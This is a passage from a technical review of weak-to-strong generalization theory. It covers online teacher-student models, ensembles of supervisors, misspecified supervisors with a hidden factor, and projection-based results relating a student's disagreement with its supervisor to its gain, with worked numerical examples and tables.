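With output noise included, the supervisor's error is ½(l_B² − 1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5, and the student's is ½(l_J² − 1 + 0.2 + 0.4) = ½(l_J² − 0.4). A student with η = 0.3 ends with an error of about 0.37, below the supervisor's, while one with η = 1.2 ends at about 1.29, well above it. The paper reports that the two errors are equal at η = 0.58, though solving the equation gives 0.59. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions agree with the calculated curves.

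Output noise, which learning cannot remove, accounts for 0.25 of the supervisor's error and 0.30 of the student's. The table therefore also gives the error between noiseless responses.

| | Overlap with target | Error with output noise | Error without output noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Student, η → 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Student, η = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
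| Student, η = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Student, η = 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Student, η = 1.2 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 0.99 |

Without output noise, the student with η = 0.3 has a PGR of 72%. The crossover is then at η = 2/3, where the student and supervisor also have the same overlap with the target. Miyoshi and Okada give η = 0.70 for the point where the overlaps are equal.

### Why a slow student comes closer to the target

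Over many examples, the updates pull the student's weights J towards the supervisor's weights B at rate η. J therefore approximates a running average of B over about the last 1/η examples per dimension. Whether this average is better than the supervisor depends on how quickly the supervisor's deviations from the target change.

*Statistical Mechanics of Time Domain Ensemble Learning* gives the correlation between a linear unit's deviations from the target at two moments when the unit learns from noisy labels at a constant rate, as this supervisor does. The correlation is e^(−η_B τ), where τ is the number of examples per dimension between the two moments. With η_B = 1, it falls to 5% after three examples per dimension. The average of many widely spaced snapshots equals the target, because the target is what all the snapshots have in common. A slow student averages the supervisor's snapshots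 in this way, so it moves from the supervisor toward the target without ever training on the target's labels.

A lower learning rate makes the student learn more slowly. The component of the student's weights along the target comes within 5% of its final value after about 11 examples per dimension at η = 0.3, but after about 31 at η = 0.1. In the example with η = 0.3, the student's error with output noise falls below the supervisor's at α = 4.4, and its overlap with the target exceeds the supervisor's at α = 5.2. A learning rate that starts high and then falls could let the student learn quickly at first and average over more examples at the end. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) treats the choice of such a schedule as a control problem on the same kind of equations.

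The student also benefits from training on the same inputs as the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor's output is too high on some input. The student moves its weights up along that input, while the supervisor, correcting itself, moves down. Their deviations are then partly opposite, so the student's next steps towards the supervisor reduce the error it has just picked up. If the two used separate inputs, the last term of the equation for r_BJ would disappear. At η = 0.3 the student's noiseless error would be 0.15 instead of 0.07, and the crossover would fall from 0.67 to 0.49. The student would still beat the supervisor by averaging, but by a smaller margin. The same effect makes the overlap between student and supervisor briefly negative at the start of training, which Miyoshi and Okada describe as the student being delayed.

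Lowering the learning rate η reduces both the imitation error and the student error. One could therefore choose η in this model by measuring the student's agreement with the supervisor on new inputs, without any correct labels. This test would fail for a supervisor with a fixed error.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, put the averaging idea in a general form. For squared error, they prove that

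expected student error ≤ expected supervisor error − expected imitation error + remainder.

The remainder is zero when the student equals its "posterior mean" supervisor, the average of all the supervisors that could have produced this student. In the model of Miyoshi and Okada, a student that learns extremely slowly meets this condition. Without output noise, its error is 0 and its imitation error is 0.25, the same as the supervisor's error. At η = 0.3 the imitation error is 0.41 but the gain is only 0.18, because much of the disagreement comes from the student's own fluctuations. Disagreement with the supervisor therefore measures improvement only when the student has averaged out the supervisor's fluctuations well. The result also holds only on average over the supervisors that training might have produced, so it doesn't guarantee a gain over any particular one.

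### Groups of fixed supervisors

A student with several supervisors can average over them even if they are all fixed. In *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, Miyoshi and Okada consider K fixed supervisors with the same length as the target. Each has overlap R_B with the target and overlap q with every other supervisor. The student trains on the output of one supervisor at a time, chosen in turn or at random.

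Let m = q + (1 − q)/K, the average overlap over all pairs of supervisors, including each with itself. In the steady state r_J = R_B and

l_J² = m + [η/(2 − η)] (1 − m + σ_B² + σ_J²).

The first term is the squared length of the supervisors' average. The second comes from the student fluctuating as different supervisors pull it in different directions. Since r_J does not depend on K, q or η, a smaller l_J² means a lower error and a higher overlap.

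More supervisors, or more varied ones, lower m. This shortens the average but increases the fluctuations, whose coefficient η/(2 − η) is below 1 only if η < 1. A larger and more varied group therefore helps the student when η < 1, makes no difference when η = 1 and hurts when η > 1. The table gives the student error for R_B = 0.7 and q = 0.49 without output noise, where each supervisor's error is 0.30.

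| Student's learning rate | 1 supervisor | 3 supervisors | Very many supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Miyoshi and Okada explain the reversal geometrically. At η = 1, one update makes the student's response to the current input equal to the chosen supervisor's response. This overwrites what the student had learned from other supervisors about that input's direction. A smaller step keeps part of the earlier information, so it balances the supervisors against one another. A larger step overshoots, and the student swings further the more the supervisors disagree.

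The overlap between supervisors that deviate independently from the target is q = R_B² = 0.49. With very many such supervisors and a very slow student, the student's overlap with the target tends to 1. Its error still remains at 0.045, because the average of the supervisors is only 0.7 times as long as the target. Each supervisor has the right length, but part of that length comes from its deviation, which cancels in the average. The shorter length would not affect a classifier's error.

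### How correlation limits a group

The benefit of a group follows from the variance of an average. Suppose K supervisors each have mean squared error e², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, meaning that the average product of their errors is ρe². Squaring the average of the K errors gives K squares and K(K − 1) products, all divided by K². The mean squared error of the average is therefore

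[Ke² + K(K − 1)ρe²]/K² = e²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Adding supervisors reduces only the second part. At ρ = 0.2, ten supervisors reduce the squared error to 28% of a single supervisor's, and no number of them can reduce it below 20%. Equivalently, K supervisors reduce the error as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones would, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

The group in the table satisfies the same formula. For R_B = 0.7, each supervisor's squared error without the factor of one half is 2 − 2R_B = 0.6, and the average product of two supervisors' errors is 1 − 2R_B + q. At q = 0.49 this product is 0.09, so the correlation ρ is 0.15. The supervisors deviate independently, but their errors are still correlated because they share the error of an average that is shorter than the target. At q = 0.6 the correlation is 0.33, and the best possible student error rises from 0.045 to 0.10.

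*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for language models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges, with an average error correlation of 0.39, was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

Supervisors acquire correlated errors when they learn from the same data. The work on averaging over time compares two kinds of average for linear learners with η = 1 and equal output noise in target and learner. If very many learners train simultaneously on the same noisy labels, their average has half the error of a single learner. An average of equally many widely spaced snapshots of one learner has a quarter of a single learner's error, and what remains is the noise in the target's output. The simultaneous learners have all learned from the same label noise, so averaging removes only the noise they do not share.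 The snapshots depend on almost entirely different examples, so they share little of that label noise. A single moving supervisor can therefore be more useful to a slow student than a large group of supervisors trained on the same data.

When supervisors differ in quality, the squared error of a weighted average of their labels depends on the average product of errors for every pair of supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the weights that minimize this error can still be poor for a student that inherits only some of the supervisors' errors.

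### Hebbian and perceptron learning

For classifiers, the result depends on the learning rule. Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada (2007), in *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, analyse a group of fixed perceptrons. A Hebb student's overlap with the target rises steadily to

R_J = R_B / √(q + (1 − q)/K),

whatever the learning rate. The Hebb rule sums all the examples with equal weight, so its memory never fades and it needs no small step to average over the group. For R_B = 0.7, a single supervisor and its student both end with an error of 25%. With q = 0.49, three supervisors reduce the student's error to 17% and ten to 10%, and a very large group reduces it to zero. With q = 0.8, even a very large group leaves 21%.

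Under perceptron learning, the student changes its weights only when its label differs from the supervisor's. If η is small, its error first falls below the supervisors' error, and the minimum is lower for larger and more varied groups. It then rises again until it equals the error of a single supervisor, whatever K and q are. The equation for the student's component along the target contains the reason:

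dr_J/dα = η(R_B − R_J)/√(2π).

Once R_J exceeds R_B, further training reduces this component. Because there are only two possible labels, a student more accurate than its supervisor is right in most of their disagreements. If it trains only on those disagreements, most of its training labels are wrong.

Hara and Miyoshi, in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Ensemble Teacher Learning*, attribute the failure to the fact that perceptron learning ignores examples on which the student and supervisor agree. They add a margin κ, so that the student also updates when it agrees with the supervisor but its response is weaker than κ. A margin of zero gives perceptron learning, and an infinite margin gives the Hebb rule. Even κ = 0.1 makes the final error fall as the number of supervisors grows, and larger margins strengthen the effect. In their example, with R_B = 0.8, q = 0.6 and eight supervisors,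 the student's final error is 20% under perceptron learning, while the formula for the Hebb rule gives 4%.

Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, find the same rise and fall in a nonlinear case, with one moving supervisor and perceptron learning. The slow student does better than its supervisor for a time, but then its error returns to the supervisor's level, whereas the linear student keeps its advantage.

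Hirama and Hukushima (2008), in *On-line Learning of an Unlearnable True Teacher through Mobile Ensemble Teachers*, compare the effect of the supervisors' movement with the effect of their number. They train a group of supervisors on common examples until each has an overlap of about 0.76 with the target, then either freeze them or let them keep learning. A Hebb student of the frozen group reaches an overlap of at most about 0.80, however many supervisors there are. If the supervisors keep learning, the student's overlap tends to 1 even with only one supervisor. Adding supervisors to the frozen group helps so little because they have an overlap of about 0.91 with one another and share nearly 80% of their squared deviation from the target's direction.

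Hirama and Hukushima use a target that no perceptron can represent, so an overlap of 1 does not give the lowest error, and the student reaches its best performance only temporarily. They know of no rule for when to stop training.

### Noisy supervisors and weaker ones

In all these models "weak" means noisy. The supervisor has as many weights as the student, receives the same inputs and could represent everything the student can. In the linear model the student's only advantage is its lower learning rate, which the supervisor could also have used. With η_B = 0.3, the supervisor's own noiseless error would have been 0.04, lower than the 0.07 that a student with η = 0.3 achieves by following a supervisor with η_B = 1. The model therefore explains how a student can recover information that its supervisor holds only on average over time, but it does not cover a student with greater capacity or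 better features.

The model also assumes that the supervisor's weights fluctuate around the target. If they fluctuated around some other vector, a very slow student would converge to that vector. Suppose the supervisor's noiseless error is 0.25, of which 0.10 comes from the distance between this vector and the target. The student's error would then approach 0.10 and PGR would approach 60%, the share of the supervisor's error that comes from fluctuation. A supervisor that cannot represent part of the target is likely to fluctuate around a different vector. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) applies the same order parameters to a misspecified supervisor.

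The supervisors in the experiments of Burns and colleagues do not fluctuate while they label, because their training has already ended. A student that learns slowly from a frozen model therefore has no fluctuations to average over time. A group of separately trained models could provide some variation, but if they share training data and architecture, their correlated errors would limit the gain.

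The exact numbers also depend on inputs varying equally in every direction. Every component of the supervisor's deviation then fades at the same rate, and a single learning rate determines how well the student averages all of them. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) solves the noisy linear student for such inputs when the labels come directly from the target. Along a direction in which inputs hardly vary, the supervisor's deviations and the student's memory both last longer, so averaging can still work but needs many more examples.

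## A supervisor that cannot represent part of the target

A student that learns slowly can learn the target from a fluctuating supervisor because the fluctuations average out, but averaging does not supply any part of the target that the supervisor cannot represent. Kazuyuki Hara and Hideitsu Hino solve a simple case of this in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), where a hidden factor helps determine the correct output but not the supervisor's, so the student's training is exactly the same however strongly that factor affects the correct output.

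### The hidden factor

The target, supervisor and student are all soft committee machines, a kind of two-layer network. Each hidden unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network's output is the sum of the hidden units' outputs divided by the square root of the number of units. The student learns only its first-layer weights.

The target has M hidden units, split into two equal groups. The weighted sum inside each unit adds a group factor shared by the units in its group, with variance 0.5, a private part, also with variance 0.5, and a hidden factor shared by all M units, with variance δ. Each part is the input's component along a fixed direction, so the parts are independent Gaussian variables. The supervisor also has M units and the same two group factors, but its private directions differ from the target's and it lacks the hidden factor. δ therefore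 measures how much the supervisor misses. At δ = 0.15, the largest value Hara and Hino try, the hidden factor accounts for 13% of the variance inside each target unit.

The student receives the whole input, including its component along the hidden direction, so it could use the factor. But the supervisor's labels do not depend on that component, so a student that responded to it could lower its imitation error by removing the response.

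### The gap between student error and imitation error

Write t, v and s for the outputs of target, supervisor and student. Each of the three errors is half the mean squared difference between two of these outputs. Since t − s = (t − v) + (v − s), squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and halving gives

student error − imitation error = supervisor error + ⟨(t − v)(v − s)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the average. Hara and Hino call the left side the gap. The identity holds for any three functions, whatever the networks or the data. If the student imitates its supervisor perfectly, v − s is zero everywhere, so the gap equals the supervisor error, and so does the student error.

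The same identity gives the condition for weak-to-strong generalization. The student beats its supervisor exactly when ⟨(t − v)(s − v)⟩ is larger than the imitation error. The student's departure from the supervisor has to point towards the target strongly enough to outweigh its size. The very slow student of a fluctuating supervisor meets this condition by enough to make its gap negative.

### Why the learning curve does not change

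For each example x, the student changes the weights J of a hidden unit by

J ← J + (η/N)(v − s) g′ x,

where η is the learning rate, N the number of inputs and g′ the slope of the unit's S-shaped function at its current response. The target's output t does not appear. If δ changes while the supervisor stays the same, the student sees the same inputs with the same labels and makes the same updates. Its order parameters and its imitation error are therefore identical at every moment of training. This half of the central theorem is almost trivial, and it would hold for any student and any training method that uses only the supervisor's labels.

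The other half is that student error rises strictly with δ. For units with this S-shaped function, the mean product of two units' outputs is

(2/π) arcsin( C / √((1 + V₁)(1 + V₂)) ),

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of their weighted sums and C is the covariance. A larger δ adds covariance between every pair of target units, so the target's output becomes larger. It adds nothing to the covariance between a target unit and a student unit, but it increases the target unit's variance, so the student's output matches the target's less well. Both changes increase the student error.

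### How large the gap becomes

Hara and Hino calculate the errors for targets with M = 2 to 12 hidden units and students with 1 to 8, at δ = 0, 0.05 and 0.15. They train each student with a learning rate of 0.2 for 150 examples per dimension, long enough for its order parameters to settle. A one-unit student imitates badly, and its imitation error rises with the size of the target, reaching 0.34 at M = 12. For wide students, imitation error falls to about 0.09. Increasing δ does not change the imitation error, but it raises student error everywhere, most of all for large M. At M = 12 and δ = 0.15, the gap is about 0.27 and hardly depends on the student's width.

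Their formulas also give the errors of the best student that their equations allow:

| Target's hidden units | δ | Imitation error | Supervisor error | Student error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.266 | 0.180 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.440 | 0.354 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.214 | 0.127 | 0.041 |

The gap grows with M because the hidden factor moves all the target's units together. Their M contributions add up, so even after the sum is divided by √M, its square grows in proportion to M. Part of the gap's growth occurs because the target's whole output also grows with M. As a share of the error of always answering 0, the gap rises only from 20% at M = 2 to 33% at M = 12.

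The student in the table is more accurate than its supervisor by about 0.086 in every row. This advantage arises because the student does not copy the supervisor's private directions, which are unrelated to the target's. The hidden factor does not contribute to it. Hara and Hino assume that the student does not copy these directions when they simplify the order parameters, setting its overlaps with them to zero, along with all overlaps between the two groups of units. In the full equations, the student can learn some of these directions, and one that learned them all would end with the supervisor's error. The student's advantage in the table is therefore less trustworthy than the theorem, whose first half does not need the simplification.

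### Agreement with the supervisor as a test

Suppose someone trains a student without correct labels and wants to know whether δ is 0 or 0.15. The inputs, the supervisor's labels, the learning curve and the student's agreement with the supervisor on new inputs are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can tell the cases apart, however much data there is. Yet for a target with 12 units, the student error is 0.086 in one case and 0.354 in the other. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as correct labels for a sample of inputs or a second supervisor that responds to the hidden factor.

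In the learnable model of a moving supervisor, by contrast, lower imitation error went with lower student error. Agreement between student and supervisor does not by itself show which kind of supervisor one has. A rule that stops training once the imitation error settles would also stop when the supervisor cannot represent part of the target, and the student error would then have settled at a level that depends on what the supervisor misses.

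Hara and Hino recommend improving the supervisor when imitation error is small and the gap is large, because a wider student will hardly help. If imitation error is large and the gap is small, the student is probably too small. This advice seems right, but measuring the gap requires the correct answers for at least a sample. They suggest looking for substitutes, such as outside evaluations of the supervisor, but don't test any.

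In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in language models by using a third model, with 3 billion parameters, as the target. They trained a supervisor with 800 million parameters on the target's summaries, and then a student with 250 million on the supervisor's summaries. Over 50 passes through a fixed set of the supervisor's summaries, the student kept moving closer to the supervisor on new prompts, while its distance from the target first fell and then rose. The rise disappeared when the supervisor or the student wrote fresh summaries for each pass, and it was worse when the fixed set covered fewer prompts.

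In that experiment, the imitation error did give a warning. It fell as a power of training time with fresh data, but with the fixed set it departed from this pattern when the harm appeared. The warning probably depends on the cause of the harm, which was repeated training on too little varied data. The student in Hara and Hino's model never sees an example twice, and a factor missing from every label would not cause a similar departure in its learning curve.

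### Moving supervisors and a target with a reversed band

Physicists had already studied targets that neither the supervisor nor the student can represent. In the 2006 model of Urakami and colleagues, the target is a non-monotonic perceptron, which computes a weighted sum y of its inputs. It outputs the sign of y when y is outside the band from −a to a, and the opposite sign when y is inside it. They set a = 0.5, which puts 38% of inputs in the band. The supervisor and student are ordinary perceptrons, so they cannot reproduce the reversal.

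A perceptron can do better on such a target by tilting away from its direction. With an overlap of 1, the perceptron is wrong on every input in the band, which gives an error of 38.3%. If it tilts, other components of the input influence its labels near the boundary, so it gets some inputs in the band right but makes a few mistakes outside it. The error is lowest, at 28.6%, when the overlap is 0.905. *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron* analyses the same target with the signs exchanged and finds that tilting gives the lowest error whenever a is below 0.80. Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima calculate in *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules* that a perceptron trained on correct labels approaches the minimum error if it makes as few mistakes as possible on a fixed dataset and the size of that dataset is increased.

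The supervisor in the model of Urakami and colleagues learns from a stream of examples by the perceptron rule. Its weights keep moving around the target at an overlap of about 0.76, which gives an error of 30.9%. A student that learns from this supervisor by the same rule is always worse than the supervisor at a learning rate of 1.0, and better for a while at 0.2. At 0.01, the student's overlap with the target rises almost to 1 and then declines to the supervisor's 0.76. It passes 0.905, the overlap with the lowest error, once in each direction, so the student's error falls to 28.6%, climbs to about 38%, falls to 28.6% again and ends at the supervisor's 30.9%. The student and supervisor still have different weights at the end and disagree on some inputs.

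In Hirama and Hukushima's model, the frozen and moving supervisors learned from this same target. The table gives the student errors that follow from the model's overlaps.

| Student and supervisors | Lowest error during training | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb student, very many frozen supervisors | 30% | 30% |
| Hebb student, one moving supervisor | 28.6% | 38.3% |
| Slow perceptron-learning student, one moving supervisor | 28.6% | 30.9% |

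At its best point in training, a student of one moving supervisor is better than a Hebb student of any number of frozen ones. Hirama and Hukushima conclude that the supervisors' movement matters more than their number. A Hebb student keeps this advantage only if training stops in time. Otherwise its overlap tends to 1, and it ends up worse than with frozen supervisors and worse than the supervisor itself. Perceptron learning is safer because the student stays at the minimum for some time and then loses only its advantage.

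By averaging, the student can recover the direction around which its supervisor moves, but not the reversed band, because no perceptron can represent it. The student in Hara and Hino's model likewise cannot recover the hidden factor.

### When a student can learn what its supervisor lacks

Hara and Hino present their model as compression, where a large network teaches a small one. Their student has at most 8 hidden units, and the supervisor has as many as the target. This setup limits the phase diagrams more than the theorem, because a larger student would receive the same labels, which would still contain no information about the hidden factor. The student also starts with no information about that factor. Earlier training could supply it, as *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in another model.

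The more restrictive assumption is that the hidden factor is independent of everything the supervisor responds to, because real features often occur together. Suppose a supervisor recognizes dogs only by their faces. It correctly labels photographs that show both a face and a tail, and a student can learn from these photographs that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then recognize a dog from its tail alone, which the supervisor cannot do.

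*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) bases its account on a supervisor that has no access to the hard patterns in the data, as in the model of Hara and Hino. In this account, the number of examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern determines how well the student learns the hard ones. With very few such examples, the student may fail on the hard patterns and even get worse on the easy ones. With many, it approaches the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. A student can therefore learn a feature that its supervisor cannot represent if the supervisor's labels correlate with that feature. In the model of Hara and Hino, this correlation is exactly zero.

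*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that gradient descent can exploit such a correlation. In its model, a hard signal can appear with either sign, so a linear supervisor cannot use it and is right only half the time on inputs with hard signals alone. If such inputs make up 20% of the data, the supervisor's error is at least 10%. The student is a two-layer network that can respond to both signs. With plentiful data and enough inputs that contain both kinds of signal, its error falls close to zero early in training, while it still disagrees with a substantial share of the supervisor's labels. In the paper's experiments, continuing to train until the student fitted every label raised its error almost to the supervisor's.

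## Which of the supervisor's errors a linear student inherits

A student can copy only those of its supervisor's mistakes that it can represent. For a linear student, these are the mistakes that can be written as weighted sums of its fixed features. The standard example of a linear student is a pretrained network in which developers train only the last layer.

### Projection onto the student's functions

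Functions of the input can be treated as vectors. The squared distance between two functions is the mean squared difference between their outputs, and two functions are perpendicular if the product of their outputs averages zero. Errors below are these squared distances, without the conventional factor of one half. The functions a linear student can express form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. With unlimited data and no penalty, least squares gives the supervisor's projection, which is the point in this subspace closest to the supervisor. The difference between the supervisor and its projection is perpendicular to the subspace.

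The supervisor's function is the sum of the target and the supervisor's error, and projection acts on each separately. The student keeps the part of each that it can express and loses the perpendicular rest. Let A be the squared length of the part of the target that the student cannot express. Let C be the squared length of the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express and therefore copies, and F that of the part it filters out. Then

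supervisor error = C + F, student error = A + C, gain = F − A.

For example, let u and v be perpendicular functions of length 1, and suppose the student can express only multiples of u. If the target is 3u and the supervisor is 4u + 2v, the supervisor's error is 1 + 4 = 5. The student learns 4u and has an error of 1. A second supervisor, 5u + v, also has an error of 5, but its student learns 5u and has an error of 4.

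A student that could also express v would copy either supervisor exactly and gain nothing. Adding features reduces A if the target needs them, but it also lets the student copy more of the supervisor's error. "Strong" in this model therefore means having features that suit the target rather than many features.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

If the student can express the target, A is zero and the three functions form a right triangle. The target and the student both lie in the student's subspace, and the line from the student to the supervisor is perpendicular to it, so the right angle is at the student. By Pythagoras,

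supervisor error = student error + imitation error.

So the gain equals the imitation error, which anyone can measure without correct labels. In the first example, the imitation error is 4, and the error falls from 5 to 1.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved this result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and called the imitation error the misfit. Their theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor and covers any convex set of student functions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. If the angle at the student were less than 90°, a small step from the student towards the target would bring it closer to the supervisor. Convexity keeps that step within the set, so training would already have moved the student closer. The angle must therefore be at least 90°, and the gain is at least the misfit.

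The assumption about the target matters much more. If the student cannot express all of it, the relation becomes

gain = imitation error − 2 × (average product of the inexpressible parts of target and supervisor).

If the target in the example is changed to 3u + 1.41v, then A = 2. The supervisors 4u + 3.41v and 4u − 0.59v both have an error of 5, and both produce the student 4u, whose error is 3. The gain is 2 in each case, but the imitation error is 11.7 with the first supervisor and 0.34 with the second. With a perfect supervisor, the imitation error would be 2, and the student's error would be 2 higher than the supervisor's.

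Charikar and colleagues observed such a loss when they had an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one. The disagreement between the two networks then measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened when the two-layer network supervised the eight-layer one and the researchers reduced pretraining from ten tasks of 2,000 examples each to five tasks of 250, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

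By the triangle inequality, the student is certain to beat its supervisor if the imitation error exceeds 4A, where A is the error the student would have after unlimited training on correct labels. But A cannot be determined from the supervisor's labels.

Charikar and colleagues also used the relation to choose among eight students that predicted properties of molecules, each trained by a different supervisor. They estimated each student's error by subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error on correct labels, then picked the student with the lowest estimate. It was the best student on two of three datasets. The ranking was useful even though, on one of these two datasets, the chosen student's estimated error was −0.89, which is impossible, and its actual error was 1.39.

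### Cross-entropy in place of squared error

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to every Bregman divergence, meaning any loss that measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent. These losses include squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the student. The Pythagorean inequality holds for these losses too, but KL divergence brings two complications.

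KL divergence is not symmetric. Ordinary training weights the mismatch between student and supervisor by the supervisor's probabilities, while the theorem requires the reverse, with the student's probabilities as weights. Suppose the correct probability of "yes" is 0.7 for every input, and the student can give only one probability for all inputs. The supervisor gives 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.5 for the other half. The reversed objective averages the log-odds, so the student gives 0.75. The divergence of the target from the prediction falls from 0.118 for the supervisor to 0.006 for the student, and the difference of 0.112 is exactly the divergence that remains between student and supervisor. Ordinary training would average the probabilities and give 0.7, the correct value. So the theorem requires the reversed order, but that order does not always give a better student than ordinary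 training.

The second complication is that the usual classifiers do not form a convex set, because the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k logistic classifiers, with k = 100 in most of their experiments. They prove that the gain falls short of the misfit by at most a term of order 1/√k. This guarantee covers the loss but not accuracy.

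In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments on text and images, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. One important reason is that the students could not express the target, as shown by their substantial loss even after training on correct labels. Misfit and gain agreed more closely when the supervisor's and student's losses were measured against the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, which a student can necessarily express.

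### Noise along shared and separate features

A supervisor with good features can still make errors because it learned from few labels. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. They describe each model by its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its features vary. For real networks, whose features vary at least slightly in almost every direction, they count only the directions needed to retain about 99% of the variance.

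Let the supervisor and student have intrinsic dimensions d_w and d_s, and let d_sw be the number of dimensions they share. A partly shared dimension counts as the squared cosine of the angle between the two models' directions. The supervisor fits n labels that contain noise of variance σ², and the student fits N labels from the supervisor. With Gaussian features, the noise contributes

σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)]

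to the student's error. In the shared dimensions, the student can express the supervisor's error and copies it, however large N is. In the supervisor's remaining dimensions, the student cannot express the error. There it acts on the student like random label noise, which averaging over N examples reduces by the factor d_s/N.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a supervisor that recognizes a car's brand from its design and a student that recognizes it from the logo. The label noise that misled the supervisor about designs is almost unrelated to logos, so the student averages it out. A student with exactly the supervisor's features would inherit all of the error, so whether an error is systematic or independent depends on the student.

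The simulations use a supervisor with 200 dimensions and a student with 100. Noise in a least-squares supervisor contributes σ²d_w/(n − d_w − 1) to the error on new inputs. At n = 1,000, this gives the following comparison.

| Shared dimensions | Student's share of the supervisor's noise error, N = 1,000 | The same with unlimited N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 5% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45% |

Training the student directly on the supervisor's 1,000 original labels would leave it with 44%. Weak supervision is clearly worthwhile in the first row, but in the second it is slightly worse than direct training, even with unlimited data. Similarly, in the simulations, the student sometimes failed to beat even its supervisor when the label noise was too small to dominate the error.

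### What the supervisor's features miss

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) also considers errors that come from the supervisor's features. A supervisor trained on correct labels still makes errors where its features cannot represent the target, and the student inherits the part of this error that its own features can represent.

Suppose the target is u and the student's only feature is also u. The supervisor's only feature is tilted away from u by 30°, so its best fit to the target is 0.75u + 0.43v, where v is perpendicular to u. The supervisor's error is 0.25. The student learns 0.75u and has an error of only 0.0625, because it can't represent the supervisor's error along v. The student would learn nothing about a target component perpendicular to everything the supervisor can express, like the hidden factor in Hara and Hino's model.

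For finite data, Xue and colleagues divide a model's features into a principal part, where a training sample reliably reflects the whole population, and a remainder. The remainder either has little effect or gives each training example a direction nearly its own. The student can use such directions to fit every wrong label in its training set without repeating the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Fitting every label raised the student's error in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, but Xue and colleagues' analysis shows that the harm depends on the features.

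Xue and colleagues measure the inherited error, C in the projection formula, as the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of a copy trained on correct labels. When regularization is small and the features are well behaved, the student's error is approximately C plus the copy's error, as the geometry implies.

### Choosing supervisors for a particular student

Li and Cai show that, as a result, the most accurate supervisor may not produce the most accurate student. Suppose two pairs of supervisors each have errors of 8 and 2, and the student has A = 2. In the first pair, the student can express the error of 2 but not the error of 8, so its own error is 4 when trained on the more accurate supervisor and 2 when trained on the less accurate one. In the second pair, the student can express only the error of 8, so its own error is 2 when trained on the more accurate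 supervisor and 10 when trained on the less accurate one. The average supervisor error is 5 in both pairs, but the average student error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second.

Li and Cai construct an example in which training many students and comparing their outputs cannot reveal the right choice. The input consists of three independent coin flips u, z and v, each +1 or −1, and the student can express only weighted sums of u and z. Supervisor 1 outputs 2u + z + v, and its student learns 2u + z. Supervisor 2 outputs −2u + z − v, and its student learns −2u + z. The target is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v.

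| | Target ½u + v | Target −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student error with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the students are the same in both columns, but training on supervisor 1's labels raises the error by 1 in the first column and lowers it by 3 in the second. Each student's imitation error is 1 in both columns, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Agreement between the supervisors does not help either, because the only component they agree on is z, a mistake they share. Equal weights are the safest choice, but without correct labels, no method of choosing weights can guarantee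 an expected student error below 2.25 for both targets.

If the student can express the target, its disagreement with its own supervisor measures how far it has improved on that supervisor, but not which student is best. For example, if the target is either ½u or −½u, we know that each student's gain equals its imitation error, which is 1, but the best weights still depend on the sign.

### The value of a few correct labels

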